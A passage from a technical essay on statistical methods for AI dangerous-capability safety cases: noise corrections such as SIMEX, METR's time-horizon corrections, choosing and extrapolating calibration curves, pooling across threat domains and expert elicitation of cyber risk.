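1. The analyst adds random noise to the scores, with a variance λ times that of the noise already there, for several values of λ such as 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2.
2. The analyst refits the line many times at each λ and averages the slopes.
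3. The analyst fits a curve, the *extrapolant*, to the average slope as a function of λ.
4. The analyst extends that curve back to λ = −1, where the total noise would be zero.

For the worked data set, the slope would fall from 0.30 at λ = 0 to about 0.26 at λ = 1 and 0.23 at λ = 2. *Generalizations to Corrections for the Effects of Measurement Error* (2021) lists three common extrapolants: a straight line, a quadratic, and a constant plus a term of the form *b*/(*c* + λ). The third has the right shape for a simple linear regression and reproduces the reliability correction, while the other two correct too little. *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates* (2026) notes that in most other settings the correct form is unknown, so the analyst must estimate it from the simulations.

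SIMEX is useful when the noise level differs between data points. *Measurement errors in control risk regression* applies it to collections of medical trials, adding noise to match each trial's known error. An analyst could do the same for anchored models scored on different numbers of benchmarks.

A *Bayesian model with latent scores* treats each true score as an unknown:

measured score ~ Normal(true score, its standard error)

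true score ~ Normal(μ, τ)

log-odds ~ Normal(α + β × true score, σ)

The model needs a standard error for every score and priors for μ, τ, α, β and σ, and it estimates everything together. The candidate has its own standard error and prior, so the choices in the earlier table become explicit assumptions. The model also needs some outside information about the noise. Jiang and Ma note that with normal distributions, the data cannot identify the slope if both the score noise and the outcome scatter are unknown, and that repeated measurements solve this. A prior would hide the problem but not solve it.

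The table shows the methods' results for the six models, with score noise of 1.5 and a true score of 7 for the candidate. The SIMEX slopes do not account for the extra chance variation from having only six points.

| Method | Slope | Prediction at 7 |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.30 | 75% |
| Reliability correction | 0.36 | 82% |
| SIMEX, straight line | 0.33 | 79% |
| SIMEX, quadratic | 0.35 | 81% |
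| Deming regression, δ = 0.04 | 0.32 | 78% |
| Latent scores, maximum likelihood | 0.33 | 79% |

The methods disagree about the verdict because the assumed noise is larger than the six points suggest. If the scores had noise of 1.5 and the true slope were 0.36, the points should scatter around the fitted line by at least 0.49, but they scatter by only 0.40. The correlation shows the same conflict, because correcting it for noise by dividing by the square root of the reliability gives 0.95/√0.84 = 1.04, and a correlation can't exceed 1. Deming regression can't produce a slope above 0.33 for these data, whatever ratio of error variances is assumed, and the latent-score model reaches the same limit because it doesn't allow negative scatter.

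The noise could still be 1.5, because with only four degrees of freedom, scatter as low as 0.40 would occur more than a third of the time. An analyst with good repeated measurements should trust them over a residual calculated from six points. But if the noise estimate is a guess, an impossible correlation is a reason to lower it.

Nab and Groenwold (2021) compared the reliability correction with SIMEX for epidemiologists in *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation*. They found a median bias of 0.8% for the reliability correction and −19% for SIMEX. The 95% intervals from SIMEX contained the true value only 85% of the time in the median scenario. They recommend the reliability correction, but their smallest simulated study had 125 subjects, and neither method is likely to do as well with six.

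As given here, all four methods assume that errors in the score are unrelated to errors in the outcome. Berglund mentions a dispute over this assumption in a study of salt and blood pressure. For AI models, the assumption fails if evaluators use the same scaffold for the benchmarks and the anchor study, because a bug that handicaps one model would lower both of that model's results. If the two errors had a correlation of 0.5 and the outcome error had a standard deviation of 0.3, the reliability correction would give 79.7% for the candidate at 7 instead of 82%.

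### METR's correction for noisy task lengths

In March 2026, METR used SIMEX on its time horizons, where the noisy predictor is task length. METR measures a horizon by fitting a logistic curve to a model's success rate as a function of the logarithm of the time a person would need. It gets that time from skilled people who completed the task while being timed or, if there is no such measurement, from a researcher's estimate.

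METR measured the noise by comparing different people's times on the same task, and by comparing estimates with completion times for tasks that had both. The error in a single person's time had a standard deviation of 0.78 in natural logarithms, and averaging *n* people's times reduces this to 0.78/√*n*. For the researchers' estimates, the standard deviation was 1.05. About 80% of individual times were therefore within a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four.

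Noise in task lengths makes each model's success curve too flat, as in any diluted regression, but here the flatter curve exaggerates the capability of the strongest models. They pass most of the tasks in the suite, so a flatter curve has to extend further before it falls to 50%. Put another way, the longest lengths in a noisy list are probably overestimates, so a model that passes those tasks gets credit for more hours than it managed. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite are eight hours or longer.

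For each level of added noise, λ, METR created 200 altered data sets and refitted the curve. It assumed that the horizon changes exponentially with λ and extended that trend back to λ = −1. The correction cut Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes, and raised its 80% horizon by 9%, to 1 hour 16 minutes. The 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5 changed little, presumably because they were further from the upper end of the task suite's range.

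The size of the correction is very uncertain. Across the middle 95% of the altered data sets, adding as much noise as the data already contained changed Opus 4.6's horizon by anything from nothing to a 150% increase. The correction also depends on the curve used to extrapolate. METR's exponential trend implies an average increase of 57% at λ = 1, and a straight line through that value and the original horizon would give a corrected horizon of about five hours. METR calculated only point estimates of the corrected horizons and considers a reduction anywhere from 0 to 60% possible for frontier models.

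METR also repeated the correction with other curve shapes. The shapes with a fixed formula gave corrected 50% horizons between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes, closer together than before the correction. LOESS, which fits many small local lines, failed because its curve sometimes never crossed 50% when noise was added, so there was no horizon to extrapolate from. Restricting the data to private tasks lowered the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes before the correction and to 5 hours 20 minutes after it.

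In a cruder check, METR capped every task length at eight hours. This had a smaller effect, lowering recent models' 50% horizons by 10 to 15%. The cap affects only the longest tasks, and it would lower the horizons somewhat even if the lengths were accurate.

In an earlier post, METR reported that adding independent noise to the human times had minimal impact on its results. That post was mainly about the long-run rate of progress, which is measured over such a wide range of task lengths that errors of this size hardly affect it. But METR warned that most of the longer tasks lacked human times, so systematic errors there could distort the recent trend.

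If a calibration curve uses time horizons as capability scores, the correction would affect models unevenly. Opus 4.6 would move down by about two-thirds of a doubling, while the older anchored models would stay roughly where they were. The strongest anchor outcome would then be paired with a lower score, which would make the fitted line steeper. The line would predict too high an outcome for a candidate whose own horizon had not been corrected in the same way.

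## Choosing the curve and extending it to the harm threshold

Correcting for noise changed the slope of the calibration curve but not its shape, which is still a straight line on log-odds. The six anchor outcomes provide little evidence about whether that shape is right. The candidate at 7 lies beyond all six anchors, so its verdict can depend entirely on the shape chosen.

### Six shapes through the same six points

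A link function converts a linear function of the capability score, η = *a* + *b* × score, into a share between 0 and 100%. Each common choice corresponds to a different assumption about how success occurs.

| Link function | Share completed | A process that would produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1/(1 + exp(−η)) | Each point of capability multiplies the odds of success by a constant |
| Probit | area under a bell curve up to η | Success occurs when ability plus bell-shaped luck exceeds the difficulty |
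| Complementary log-log | 1 − exp(−exp(η)) | One workable route is enough, and the expected number of routes found grows by a constant factor per point |
| Log-log | exp(−exp(−η)) | One fatal obstacle is enough to fail, and the expected number of obstacles shrinks by a constant factor per point |

An analyst who knew the process could choose the curve that matches it. Finding a single weakness in a company's software resembles the third row, and getting through a long chain of steps without a fatal mistake resembles the fourth. A realistic network exercise involves both, so these descriptions don't determine which curve to use.

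The table below gives the results for the worked data set. For each link function, the analyst converts the six shares to η, fits a least-squares line and converts the fitted values back to shares. The table also includes a straight line fitted to the raw shares and a curve fitted on log-odds, which adds a term for the square of the score. The typical miss is the root-mean-square gap between the fitted and observed shares.

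| Shape | Typical miss, percentage points | Prediction at 2 | Prediction at 7 | Score at which it reaches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line on shares | 8.7 | 42% | 70% | 8.78 |
| Log-log | 8.4 | 43% | 71% | 9.50 |
| Probit | 7.5 | 41% | 74% | 8.14 |
| Logistic | 7.3 | 40% | 75% | 7.95 |
| Complementary log-log | 6.7 | 38% | 80.4% | 6.95 |
| Logistic with a curvature term | 6.5 | 37% | 85% | 6.39 |

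At a score of 2, all six curve shapes give predictions within six percentage points of each other. At a score of 7, their predictions range from 70% to 85%, and two of the curves put the candidate over the 80% harm threshold. One of those two, the complementary log-log, has no more parameters than the ordinary logistic line.

The shapes that fit best also give the highest predictions at 7, because the strongest model's 72% lies above every fitted curve and the shapes that rise faster at the top come closer to it. But the best and worst fits differ by only about two percentage points in typical miss. An anchor study with 25 attempts has a standard error of up to ten points, so repeating the six studies could easily change how the shapes rank.

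A formal test of the curvature term also comes out inconclusive. The curved line is

log-odds = −1.19 + 0.3 × score + 0.016 × score²

Adding the squared term reduces the sum of squared residuals from 0.63 to 0.48. The *F* statistic is that reduction, 0.154, divided by the residual variance, 0.159, which gives 0.97. If the true relation were straight, a value at least that large would occur about 40% of the time. This result doesn't show that the relation is straight, because the test could detect only a very strong bend. With three degrees of freedom left, *F* would have to exceed 10 to be significant at the 5% level. The 95% confidence interval for the curved line at a score of 7 runs from 36% to 98%.

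The straight line predicts better in the leave-one-out check, with a typical error of 0.55 in log-odds against 0.68 for the curve. Most of that difference comes from the strongest model, and so does the curvature. If that model had completed 56% of the steps instead of 72%, the estimated curvature would be zero.

Flexible monotone curves assume only that the outcome never falls as the score rises. The simplest, *isotonic regression*, fits a step function. In the worked data set, it leaves four outcomes unchanged and averages the two that are out of order, 37% and 33%, to 35%. Above a score of 5, software extends the last step at 72% by convention, but the assumption allows any outcome from 72% to 100% for the candidate, which scores 7.

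The capability scale also depends on an assumed curve. Ho and colleagues related capability to benchmark scores with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, because they expected accuracy to rise roughly in a straight line between "too easy" and "too hard", with smooth transitions at either end. A different curve could stretch the top of the scale without changing the order of the models. If it moved the candidate from 7 to 8 and left the anchored models in place, the logistic line would predict 80.2%.

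### Floors and ceilings

All four link functions run from 0 to 100%, and real tests may not. Ho and colleagues note that random guessing gives about 25% on four-option multiple-choice questions, and that errors in a benchmark can hold even a perfect model below 100%. The general form is

outcome = floor + (ceiling − floor) × logistic(*a* + *b* × score)

In a human trial, the floor is the success rate people achieve without the model. The internet-only group in the wet-lab trial completed the central tasks 6.6% of the time, so a useless model would score about that, not zero. In the worked data set, a floor of 5% would raise the prediction for the candidate at 7 from 75% to 79%, and a floor of 6% would raise it to just over 80%. The weakest model's 9% is compatible with either floor.

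Broken tasks put a ceiling on the curve. Suppose a fault in the exercise makes 10% of the steps impossible. The refitted curve predicts that the candidate completes 73% of all steps, which looks safer than before. But that is 81% of the steps that can be completed, and there is no reason to expect a real target to have the same faults. If a quarter of the steps were broken, no model could reach 80%, so the inability claim would hold for every model, however capable. The harm threshold should therefore refer to working steps only.

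Six outcomes are too few to estimate a floor and a ceiling as well as a slope and an intercept, so the analyst has to set the floor and ceiling from other evidence. The floor comes from the control group's success rate, and the ceiling comes from a check that a skilled person can complete every step.

### METR's success curves for Claude Opus 4.6

METR also uses a logistic curve to estimate time horizons, but it has far more data to fit, because each model attempts about 230 tasks, typically eight times each. In March 2026, METR refitted the curve in eleven other ways to see how much the time horizons depended on the curve's shape.

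METR was worried that models occasionally fail very short tasks, which a logistic curve barely allows for. If the curve predicts 99.9% success on a group of tasks and the model achieves 90%, the fit worsens so much that a shallower slope fits the data better overall. The shallower curve then crosses 50% at a longer task length. To demonstrate this, METR changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this change only improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

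The same thing happens in the worked data set. If the *weakest* of the six models had completed 20% of its steps instead of 9%, the logistic line would flatten, and the prediction for the candidate at 7 would fall from 75% to 69%.

METR's alternatives included a logistic curve capped at 99.5%, curves with thicker tails, a Weibull survival curve, local averages and monotone splines. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 across the reasonable alternatives, and the 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. Other models were generally less sensitive to the choice of curve, because Opus 4.6 was the closest to the upper end of the task suite. The table shows four of the curves. All its figures except the first 50% horizon are approximate, because they were calculated by reversing the percentage changes that METR reports for its noise correction.

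| Success curve for Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope (METR's standard) | 12.0 hours | 1 h 10 min |
| Logistic, capped at 99.5% | 11.2 hours | 1 h 17 min |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 1 h 8 min |
| Logistic, one slope shared by all models | 8.4 hours | 1 h 36 min |

The shared-slope curve has a shorter 50% horizon and a longer 80% horizon than the standard curve, so an analyst can't call either one more cautious without first saying which success rate matters for the threat.

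METR could compare the curve shapes by cross-validation, leaving out one family of related tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. The shared slope did best on both measures of error, which suggests that estimating a separate slope for each model adds more noise than it removes. The standard logistic, the capped logistic, the Weibull and the local averages all performed about equally well, so even with hundreds of tasks, cross-validation could not settle which of them to use. It also tests predictions only within the suite's range of task lengths, so it provides little evidence about longer tasks.

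A setting in the fitting software can also affect the shape of the curve. Until 3 March, METR's fit mistakenly included a small penalty on steep slopes. Removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

METR considers the choice of tasks, which often shifts the estimate by a factor of two in either direction, a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. Its experience with the current suite supports this. After METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, the upper confidence limit for Claude Opus 4.5 dropped from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. However, the human times for 26 of those 31 tasks were estimated rather than measured.

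### Growth curves that agree about the past

The same problem arises when forecasters fit a trend through the horizons of successive models. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026) reanalysed METR's task results with item response theory, tying each task's difficulty to how long it takes humans and each model's ability to its release date. It tried four shapes for the growth of ability: a straight line, which means exponential growth in the horizon; a quadratic; a power law; and a curve that levels off. Their scores for predicting held-out data differed by at most about 6 points, which the post treats as a tie.

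| Shape of growth | 50% horizon reaches one month | 50% horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

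The linear and quadratic curves reach the first threshold ten months apart and the second more than two and a half years apart. The 95% intervals, in brackets, don't include this disagreement, because each is calculated as if its own shape were correct. The post also fits a curve that goes to infinity on a particular date. The estimated date hardly moved from the author's initial assumption, so the data carried no information about it.

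A METR staff member replied that METR has data back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that over the whole period only the straight line and a slightly steeper power law would fit well. The author refitted the four shapes to all the data and found that they still fit about equally well, although the early models add a kink that no smooth curve follows closely. A wider range of data is the best way to rule out shapes, but this range wasn't wide enough.

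The post's second claim was that METR's 80% horizons are too long by roughly a factor of ten. Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. The post argued that METR's figure describes a task of typical difficulty, and that the success rate on a randomly chosen task is lower. METR staff answered that their curve is closer to the success rate on a randomly chosen task, because the fit includes every task of a given length. For the same recent model, the post estimated an 80% horizon of about 110 minutes for a typical task and 5 minutes for a randomly chosen one, while METR's estimate was 42 minutes. The post's author accepted METR's account of what its curve measures but kept the low estimate. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He guessed that the post had counted errors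 in the estimated human times as differences in difficulty. On this evidence the factor of ten looks doubtful, but the growth shapes remain tied.

More data can separate the candidate shapes when the data bear directly on the question. In a comment on the post, Korenblit used METR's individual timings to compare three distributions for how long different people take on the same task. The Student-t distribution did best, beating the log-normal by 67 points and the Weibull by 122 on a similar held-out score. Korenblit also fitted the growth trend with a line that bends once, and found the bend in early 2024. *Stacking*, which chooses the mixture of shapes that best predicts held-out data, gave the bent line 64% of the weight and the straight line 36%, a result Korenblit called "a lean, not a clear win".

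Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a sigmoid to the horizons of 15 leading models. In their fit, growth starts to slow on 6 June 2025, eight months before their preprint. The sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. That comparison favours the sigmoid because it minimises errors in the horizon itself, while METR's line minimises errors in the horizon's logarithm. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two aren't directly comparable. They state that data alone can't rule out either kind of growth, and that they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are.

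Their own curve soon failed. A sigmoid is at half its ceiling when growth starts to slow, and METR's horizons for the leading models of mid-2025 were around 100 minutes, which implies a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes. METR measured Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a commentary from May 2026, uses the episode to argue that a trend that must eventually flatten needn't do so just when someone analyses it. METR's reason for avoiding such fits is that the early part of a sigmoid looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings.

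A curve that levels off is the dangerous choice for an inability claim. In the worked data set, a curve with a ceiling of 75% would be consistent with all six outcomes, but using it would mean clearing every future model, however high its benchmark score.

### A forecast for Claude Mythos Preview

With Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic began publishing a version of Epoch's capabilities index that adds Anthropic's internal benchmarks, but it released the values only as a plot. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* (2026), by a statistical consultant who has worked with both METR and Epoch, read the values off the plot and regressed the logarithm of METR's time horizon on them. For the 50% horizon, *R*² was above 0.99.

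The line predicted a 50% horizon of 40.3 hours for Mythos Preview and an 80% horizon of 5.5 hours. METR's longest task takes 30 hours, so the consultant said in advance that only the 80% forecast could be tested. On 8 May METR published a measurement for an early version of the model. The 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, beyond what METR can measure reliably, and the 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes. The 80% forecast was therefore about 1.8 times the measured value.

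That doesn't quite refute the relation. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* (2026) points out that Anthropic's index value was for the version launched on 7 April, while METR had tested one from February or March. AISI had found a substantial gap between two versions of the model on its cyber evaluations, so a similar gap in software engineering is plausible. Until METR measures the launch version, the relation is untested at that level of capability.

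The forecast also changed without any new measurement of Mythos Preview. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, it recalculated the index from 11 evaluations instead of 25, which shifted all the values slightly. The refitted line gave Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of 4.6 hours, still about one and a half times the early version's result.

The *R*² above 0.99 didn't reveal either problem, because *R*² measures how closely the line fits the models already on it, not whether the line continues or whether the next proxy score and the next outcome will come from the same system. The mismatch here made the forecast too high, which is harmless for an inability claim. If a developer benchmarked an early version and released a stronger one, the forecast would be too low. A forecast in a safety case should therefore name the exact version it applies to before anyone sees the result, so that nobody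 can later use a mismatch to excuse a wrong forecast.

### Three rules for the claim

The strictest rule is to make inability claims only for models whose scores lie between those of the weakest and strongest anchored models. The candidate at 2 qualifies, and all six curve shapes give it a completion rate between 37% and 43%. If we assume only that the curve rises, a model at 2 should do no better, on average, than models at 5, where the one anchored model completed 72%. This argument gives weaker support, because with 25 attempts the 72% would have a standard error of nine points. The rule allows no inability claim for the candidate at 7.

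Predictions beyond the range of the data can succeed when there is enough data. Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted the performance of stronger models from weaker ones, but they had 47 models to fit and were predicting scores on cheap benchmarks. Even without extrapolation, regression needs more models than most anchor sets contain. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) predicts a model's full benchmark score from its answers to a small subset of questions. Its methods beat existing ones except when very few models were available for fitting, and its headline comparisons used 15 or 30 models.

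The drawback of this rule is that the newest flagship will usually need its own anchor study, because it is usually stronger than every anchored model. The curve can then cover all weaker models, such as minor updates, smaller versions and models from developers further behind.

One option is to use the **worst case over plausible shapes**, accepting a claim only if every shape on a list predicts a value below the threshold. The candidate at 7 fails because the curved line predicts 85%. A candidate at 5.5, slightly outside the range, would pass this stage because the highest of the six predictions is 72%. A prediction bound is still needed to check that the model's own scatter fits within the remaining margin.

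The result depends on which curves are on the list. There is always a rising curve that passes near all six points and jumps to 100% just above 5, and allowing such curves would make this rule the same as the previous one. If a developer instead left off the complementary log-log and the curved line, the candidate at 7 would pass. The list should therefore be fixed before the candidate is scored, and it should include at least one curve that bends upwards. METR publishes a dozen fits side by side, which is a good model because readers can see how each choice changes the result.

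With equal weights, the six shapes predict an average of 76% for the candidate at 7, but two of them predict more than 80%. An analyst should therefore state the weights and use them to average each shape's probability of exceeding the threshold, instead of its central prediction.

The weights are hard to justify from six points. Akaike's information criterion, a standard formula that balances fit against the number of parameters, splits the weight between the straight and curved lines on log-odds about 54 to 46. The version corrected for small samples gives the straight line more than a million times the weight of the curved one. The two lines' weighted average prediction crosses 80% when the curved line has 52% of the weight, and the data don't show whether the right weight is above or below that.

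The weights are mostly a judgement made in advance. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* suggests that, by default, we should expect a trend nobody understands to last about as long again as it already has. By the same reasoning, a relation that has held over ten points of capability would have about a 17% chance of changing within the next two (1 − 10/12). Giving the curved line that much weight yields 77% for the candidate at 7. The analogy is loose because a range of scores isn't a length of time, and the rule doesn't predict which way the relation would change. But critics can see the number and argue for a different one.

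A developer has an interest in the outcome, which is a reason for someone else to set the weights and choose the candidate curve shapes. Staying within the range covered by the anchor studies leaves much less to negotiate, so it is the best default for a claim that a regulator has to rely on.

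## Borrowing information across threat domains and from experts

The worked data set has six anchor studies of one kind of threat. A developer has to consider several kinds, such as biological and chemical weapons, and may have only one to three anchor studies for each. A slope can't be estimated from a single study, and a line through two always fits perfectly, so its error can't be estimated. The missing information can come from other domains or from expert judgement, but both require assumptions that can't be tested with so few anchors.

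### Partial pooling

The analyst could fit a separate line in each domain, which wastes whatever the other domains reveal, or force one slope on all of them, which ignores real differences. *Partial pooling* is a compromise that treats the slopes as draws from one distribution:

domain slope ~ Normal(μ, τ)

Here μ is the average slope and τ is the standard deviation between domains. If a domain's own anchors give a slope *b* with standard error *s*, its pooled slope is

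*w* × *b* + (1 − *w*) × μ, where *w* = τ² / (τ² + *s*²)

The same arithmetic earlier pulled a candidate's lucky benchmark score towards the average, with the reliability in place of *w*.

Suppose three biology anchors give a slope of 0.6 with a standard error of 0.3, and the slopes in the other domains average 0.3. If τ is 0.1, *w* is 0.01/0.10, or 0.1, and the biology slope becomes 0.33. If τ is 0.3, *w* is 0.5 and the slope becomes 0.45.

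Each domain keeps its own intercept, because completing 40% of a network exercise and 40% of novices growing a virus are not comparable results. Suppose the biology anchors have an average score of 3 and average log-odds of −0.5. For a candidate that scores 7, the biology slope predicts 87%, which is above the 80% harm threshold. The pooled slope predicts 69% if τ is 0.1 and 79% if τ is 0.3, both below the threshold. Pooling lowers the prediction here because the biology slope is steeper than the others, and it would raise the prediction if the biology slope were flatter. A developer who decides to pool only after seeing a steep slope is therefore choosing the lower, more convenient prediction.

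In a domain with a single anchor, *w* is zero and the curve is a line through that anchor with the average slope. The analyst also has to borrow the scatter from elsewhere. With a scatter of 0.40, the standard error for a candidate four points above the anchor is

√(0.40² + 0.40² + (4τ)²)

This is 0.69 in log-odds if τ is 0.1 and 1.33 if it is 0.3.

### A prior for the variation between domains

Three to five domains provide very little information about τ. Even if the analyst knew four slopes exactly and their standard deviation was 0.2, the 95% interval for τ would run from 0.11 to 0.75.

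In practice, the slopes are estimated with error. Suppose the four domains are cyber, with the worked data set's slope of 0.3 and standard error of 0.05, biology with a slope of 0.6, and two others with slopes of 0.2 and 0.4, the last three each with a standard error of 0.3. The four slopes have a variance of 0.029, but their standard errors alone would produce a variance of about 0.068. A simple estimate of τ², the variance between domains, is the first number minus the second. Here that is negative, so it is set to zero, which means complete pooling. The domains may still differ, since standard errors of 0.3 would hide a difference of ordinary size. The four estimates are only about 2.5 times as probable if τ is 0.1 as if it is 0.3, so a modest prior preference for 0.3 would cancel this evidence.

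The table gives the biology slope under several assumptions about τ. Unlike the calculation above, it accounts for uncertainty in the average of the other slopes, which gives the biology data slightly more weight. A *half-normal* prior is the positive half of a bell curve centred on zero, so it favours small values of τ without ruling out larger ones.

| Assumption about τ | Biology slope | Prediction for the candidate at 7 |
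|---|---|---|
| Zero (complete pooling) | 0.31 | 67% |
| Half-normal prior, scale 0.1 | 0.34 | 70% |
| Fixed at 0.1 | 0.35 | 71% |
| Half-normal prior, scale 0.3 | 0.38 | 74% |
| All values from 0 to 1 equally likely | 0.41 | 76% |
| Fixed at 0.3 | 0.48 | 81% |
| No pooling | 0.60 | 87% |

The verdict depends on τ, the standard deviation of the slope across domains, which the data barely constrain. The analyst can at least work out what a given τ would imply. If the average slope is 0.3, a τ of 0.1 means that in about two-thirds of domains an extra point of capability multiplies the odds of success by between 1.2 and 1.5. A τ of 0.3 means that stronger models do worse in about one domain in six, which is hard to believe. This favors a prior for τ concentrated below 0.3, or a distribution of slopes that allows only positive values.

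But a small τ also gives the least weight to a domain's own evidence, so it is risky when that evidence suggests a steep slope. I would trust an inability claim more if it held for every row of such a table.

### Whether biology and cyber belong together

Pooling is valid only if the slopes are *exchangeable*, meaning that the analyst has no reason, before seeing the data, to expect one domain's slope to be steeper than another's. Biology and cyber slopes probably aren't exchangeable. In a network exercise the model acts alone, but in the wet-lab trial novices had to act on a model's advice, and models with strong benchmark scores gave them no detectable gain on the central tasks. An extra point of capability may well raise laboratory outcomes less than network outcomes. Borrowing the cyber slope for biology would then overestimate laboratory outcomes, which errs on the side of caution, while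 borrowing the biology slope for cyber would underestimate network outcomes.

It is more practical to pool only studies of the same kind, such as several laboratory procedures or attacks on several network ranges, than to pool different kinds and add a term for the kind of study. That term would give slopes from human trials their own average, so the analyst would treat only the remaining differences as exchangeable, but four domains provide hardly any data to estimate it.

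The slopes must also be in the same units, so biology and cyber cannot have separate capability indices. A general capability score meets this requirement, but if the same models serve as anchors in several domains, an error in one model's score shifts that model's point in each of them. The domains then agree more closely than they would if the evidence were independent.

### Five laboratory tasks in one model

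Hong and colleagues pooled results across the five tasks of their wet-lab trial because most tasks had too few successes to be informative alone. They added this to the planned analysis after the trial. They fitted four models, with and without pooling across tasks and with and without a term for each participant's skill, and compared how well each predicted data left out of the fit.

| Model | Predictive score (higher is better) |
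|---|---|
| Participant skill, tasks pooled | −309.0 |
| Participant skill, tasks separate | −310.8 |
| No participant skill, tasks pooled | −362.7 |
| No participant skill, tasks separate | −364.9 |

Accounting for skill improved the score by more than 50 points, and pooling improved it by about 2. The researchers chose the pooled model, but a 2-point difference is almost no reason to prefer it to the unpooled one. The case for pooling therefore depends on whether the five tasks are similar enough, which is a judgement about biology.

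For the three central tasks, the observed risk ratio was 0.79, but the pooled model estimates 1.32, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Pooling moved the estimate from AI slightly hindering people to slightly helping them because the model uses data from all five tasks, and people with AI did better on four of them. For a new "typical" task of the same kind, the model estimates a ratio of 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that AI helps.

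The four models broadly agreed on the average effect but differed on single tasks, as one would expect when the task estimates depend heavily on shrinkage. With only five tasks, the prior, which Hong and colleagues describe as weakly informative, also influences how far the estimates shrink. The result is a useful summary of how mid-2025 models affected novices' performance in one laboratory, but it contains no slope, so a calibration curve would need at least one more trial with stronger or weaker models.

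### Experts in place of anchors

If no similar domain exists, the analyst can ask experts what a benchmark result implies. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* for SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. They studied one step of a criminal group's attack on a large company, creating and deploying malware. Forecasters in another study had estimated that the group would have a 25% chance of succeeding at this step without AI.

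The benchmark was Cybench, a set of roughly 40 hacking puzzles. Each has a *first solve time*, which is how long the fastest human team took to solve it. The researchers picked five puzzles with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, they asked cybersecurity experts how likely the group would be to succeed if its model could solve that puzzle but nothing harder. Each expert wrote down an estimate, discussed it in one of two expert groups and then revised it, with 15 minutes per puzzle.

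The experts put the chance of success at 30–35% with the models of the time and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the whole benchmark. Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers excluded two of them for misreading what they were asked.

The second range is wide largely because the two groups disagreed. For the puzzle with a first solve time of about four hours, the final estimates were 55%, 60% and 60% in one group, and 33% and 33% in the other. In log-odds, the first group expected such a model to help more than three times as much as the second group did. The first group reasoned that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. The second thought that isolated puzzles reveal little about malware development, which involves many connected problems. More estimates of the same kind wouldn't settle this disagreement,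 and Murray and colleagues conclude that the field needs more direct tests, such as uplift studies, rather than more puzzles.

Some participants also felt inclined to raise their estimate with each new puzzle because the puzzles came in order of difficulty. This makes the elicited curve look more regular than the experts' knowledge justifies.

To use such a curve, the analyst has to convert a model's benchmark score into a "hardest puzzle solved". *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which describes SaferAI's later set of nine cyber risk models, does this with a simple rule. The researchers counted five extra puzzles as failures, which gave a score of 20 out of 42, or 48%. They assumed that the model solves the easiest 48% of the puzzles and nothing harder, which put its limit at a first solve time of about 21 minutes. They call counting the five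 puzzles as failures conservative, and it does avoid exaggerating the risk. But it also makes the model look weaker, which is the wrong direction of error for an inability claim. The rule also gives no credit to a model that fails some easy puzzles and solves a hard one.

### How far to trust the forecasts

Expert forecasts are rarely checked against an anchor study, but the wet-lab trial allows one such check. In a companion survey, subject-matter experts and *superforecasters* (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the central tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%.

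The forecast for the AI group was clearly wrong, since the trial's 95% interval for that group ends at about 13%. But the trial can't rule out the forecast of uplift, which implies an odds ratio of 2.7, because the trial's interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.2 to 3.0. Hong and colleagues note that forecasters of social science experiments also tend to overestimate effects.

An analyst can combine a forecast with an anchor outcome using the pooling formula, replacing the average with the forecast and τ with the experts' uncertainty. The forecast log odds ratio is 1.0, and the trial found −0.25 with a standard error of 0.69. If the analyst gives the forecast a standard deviation of 0.5, the combined odds ratio is 1.8. With a standard deviation of 1, it is 1.2.

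The spread of answers among experts is a reasonable starting point for that standard deviation. The analyst should not divide it by the square root of the number of experts, as one would for independent measurements, because experts read the same papers and can all be wrong in the same way. The experts must also not have seen the anchor result, or the analyst will count that result twice.

### From trial results to deaths and dollars

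Two reports from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, estimate how much harm would follow from the anchor outcome that a calibration curve predicts. They take that outcome as given, so they can't replace an anchor study, but they can help a developer decide where to set the harm threshold.

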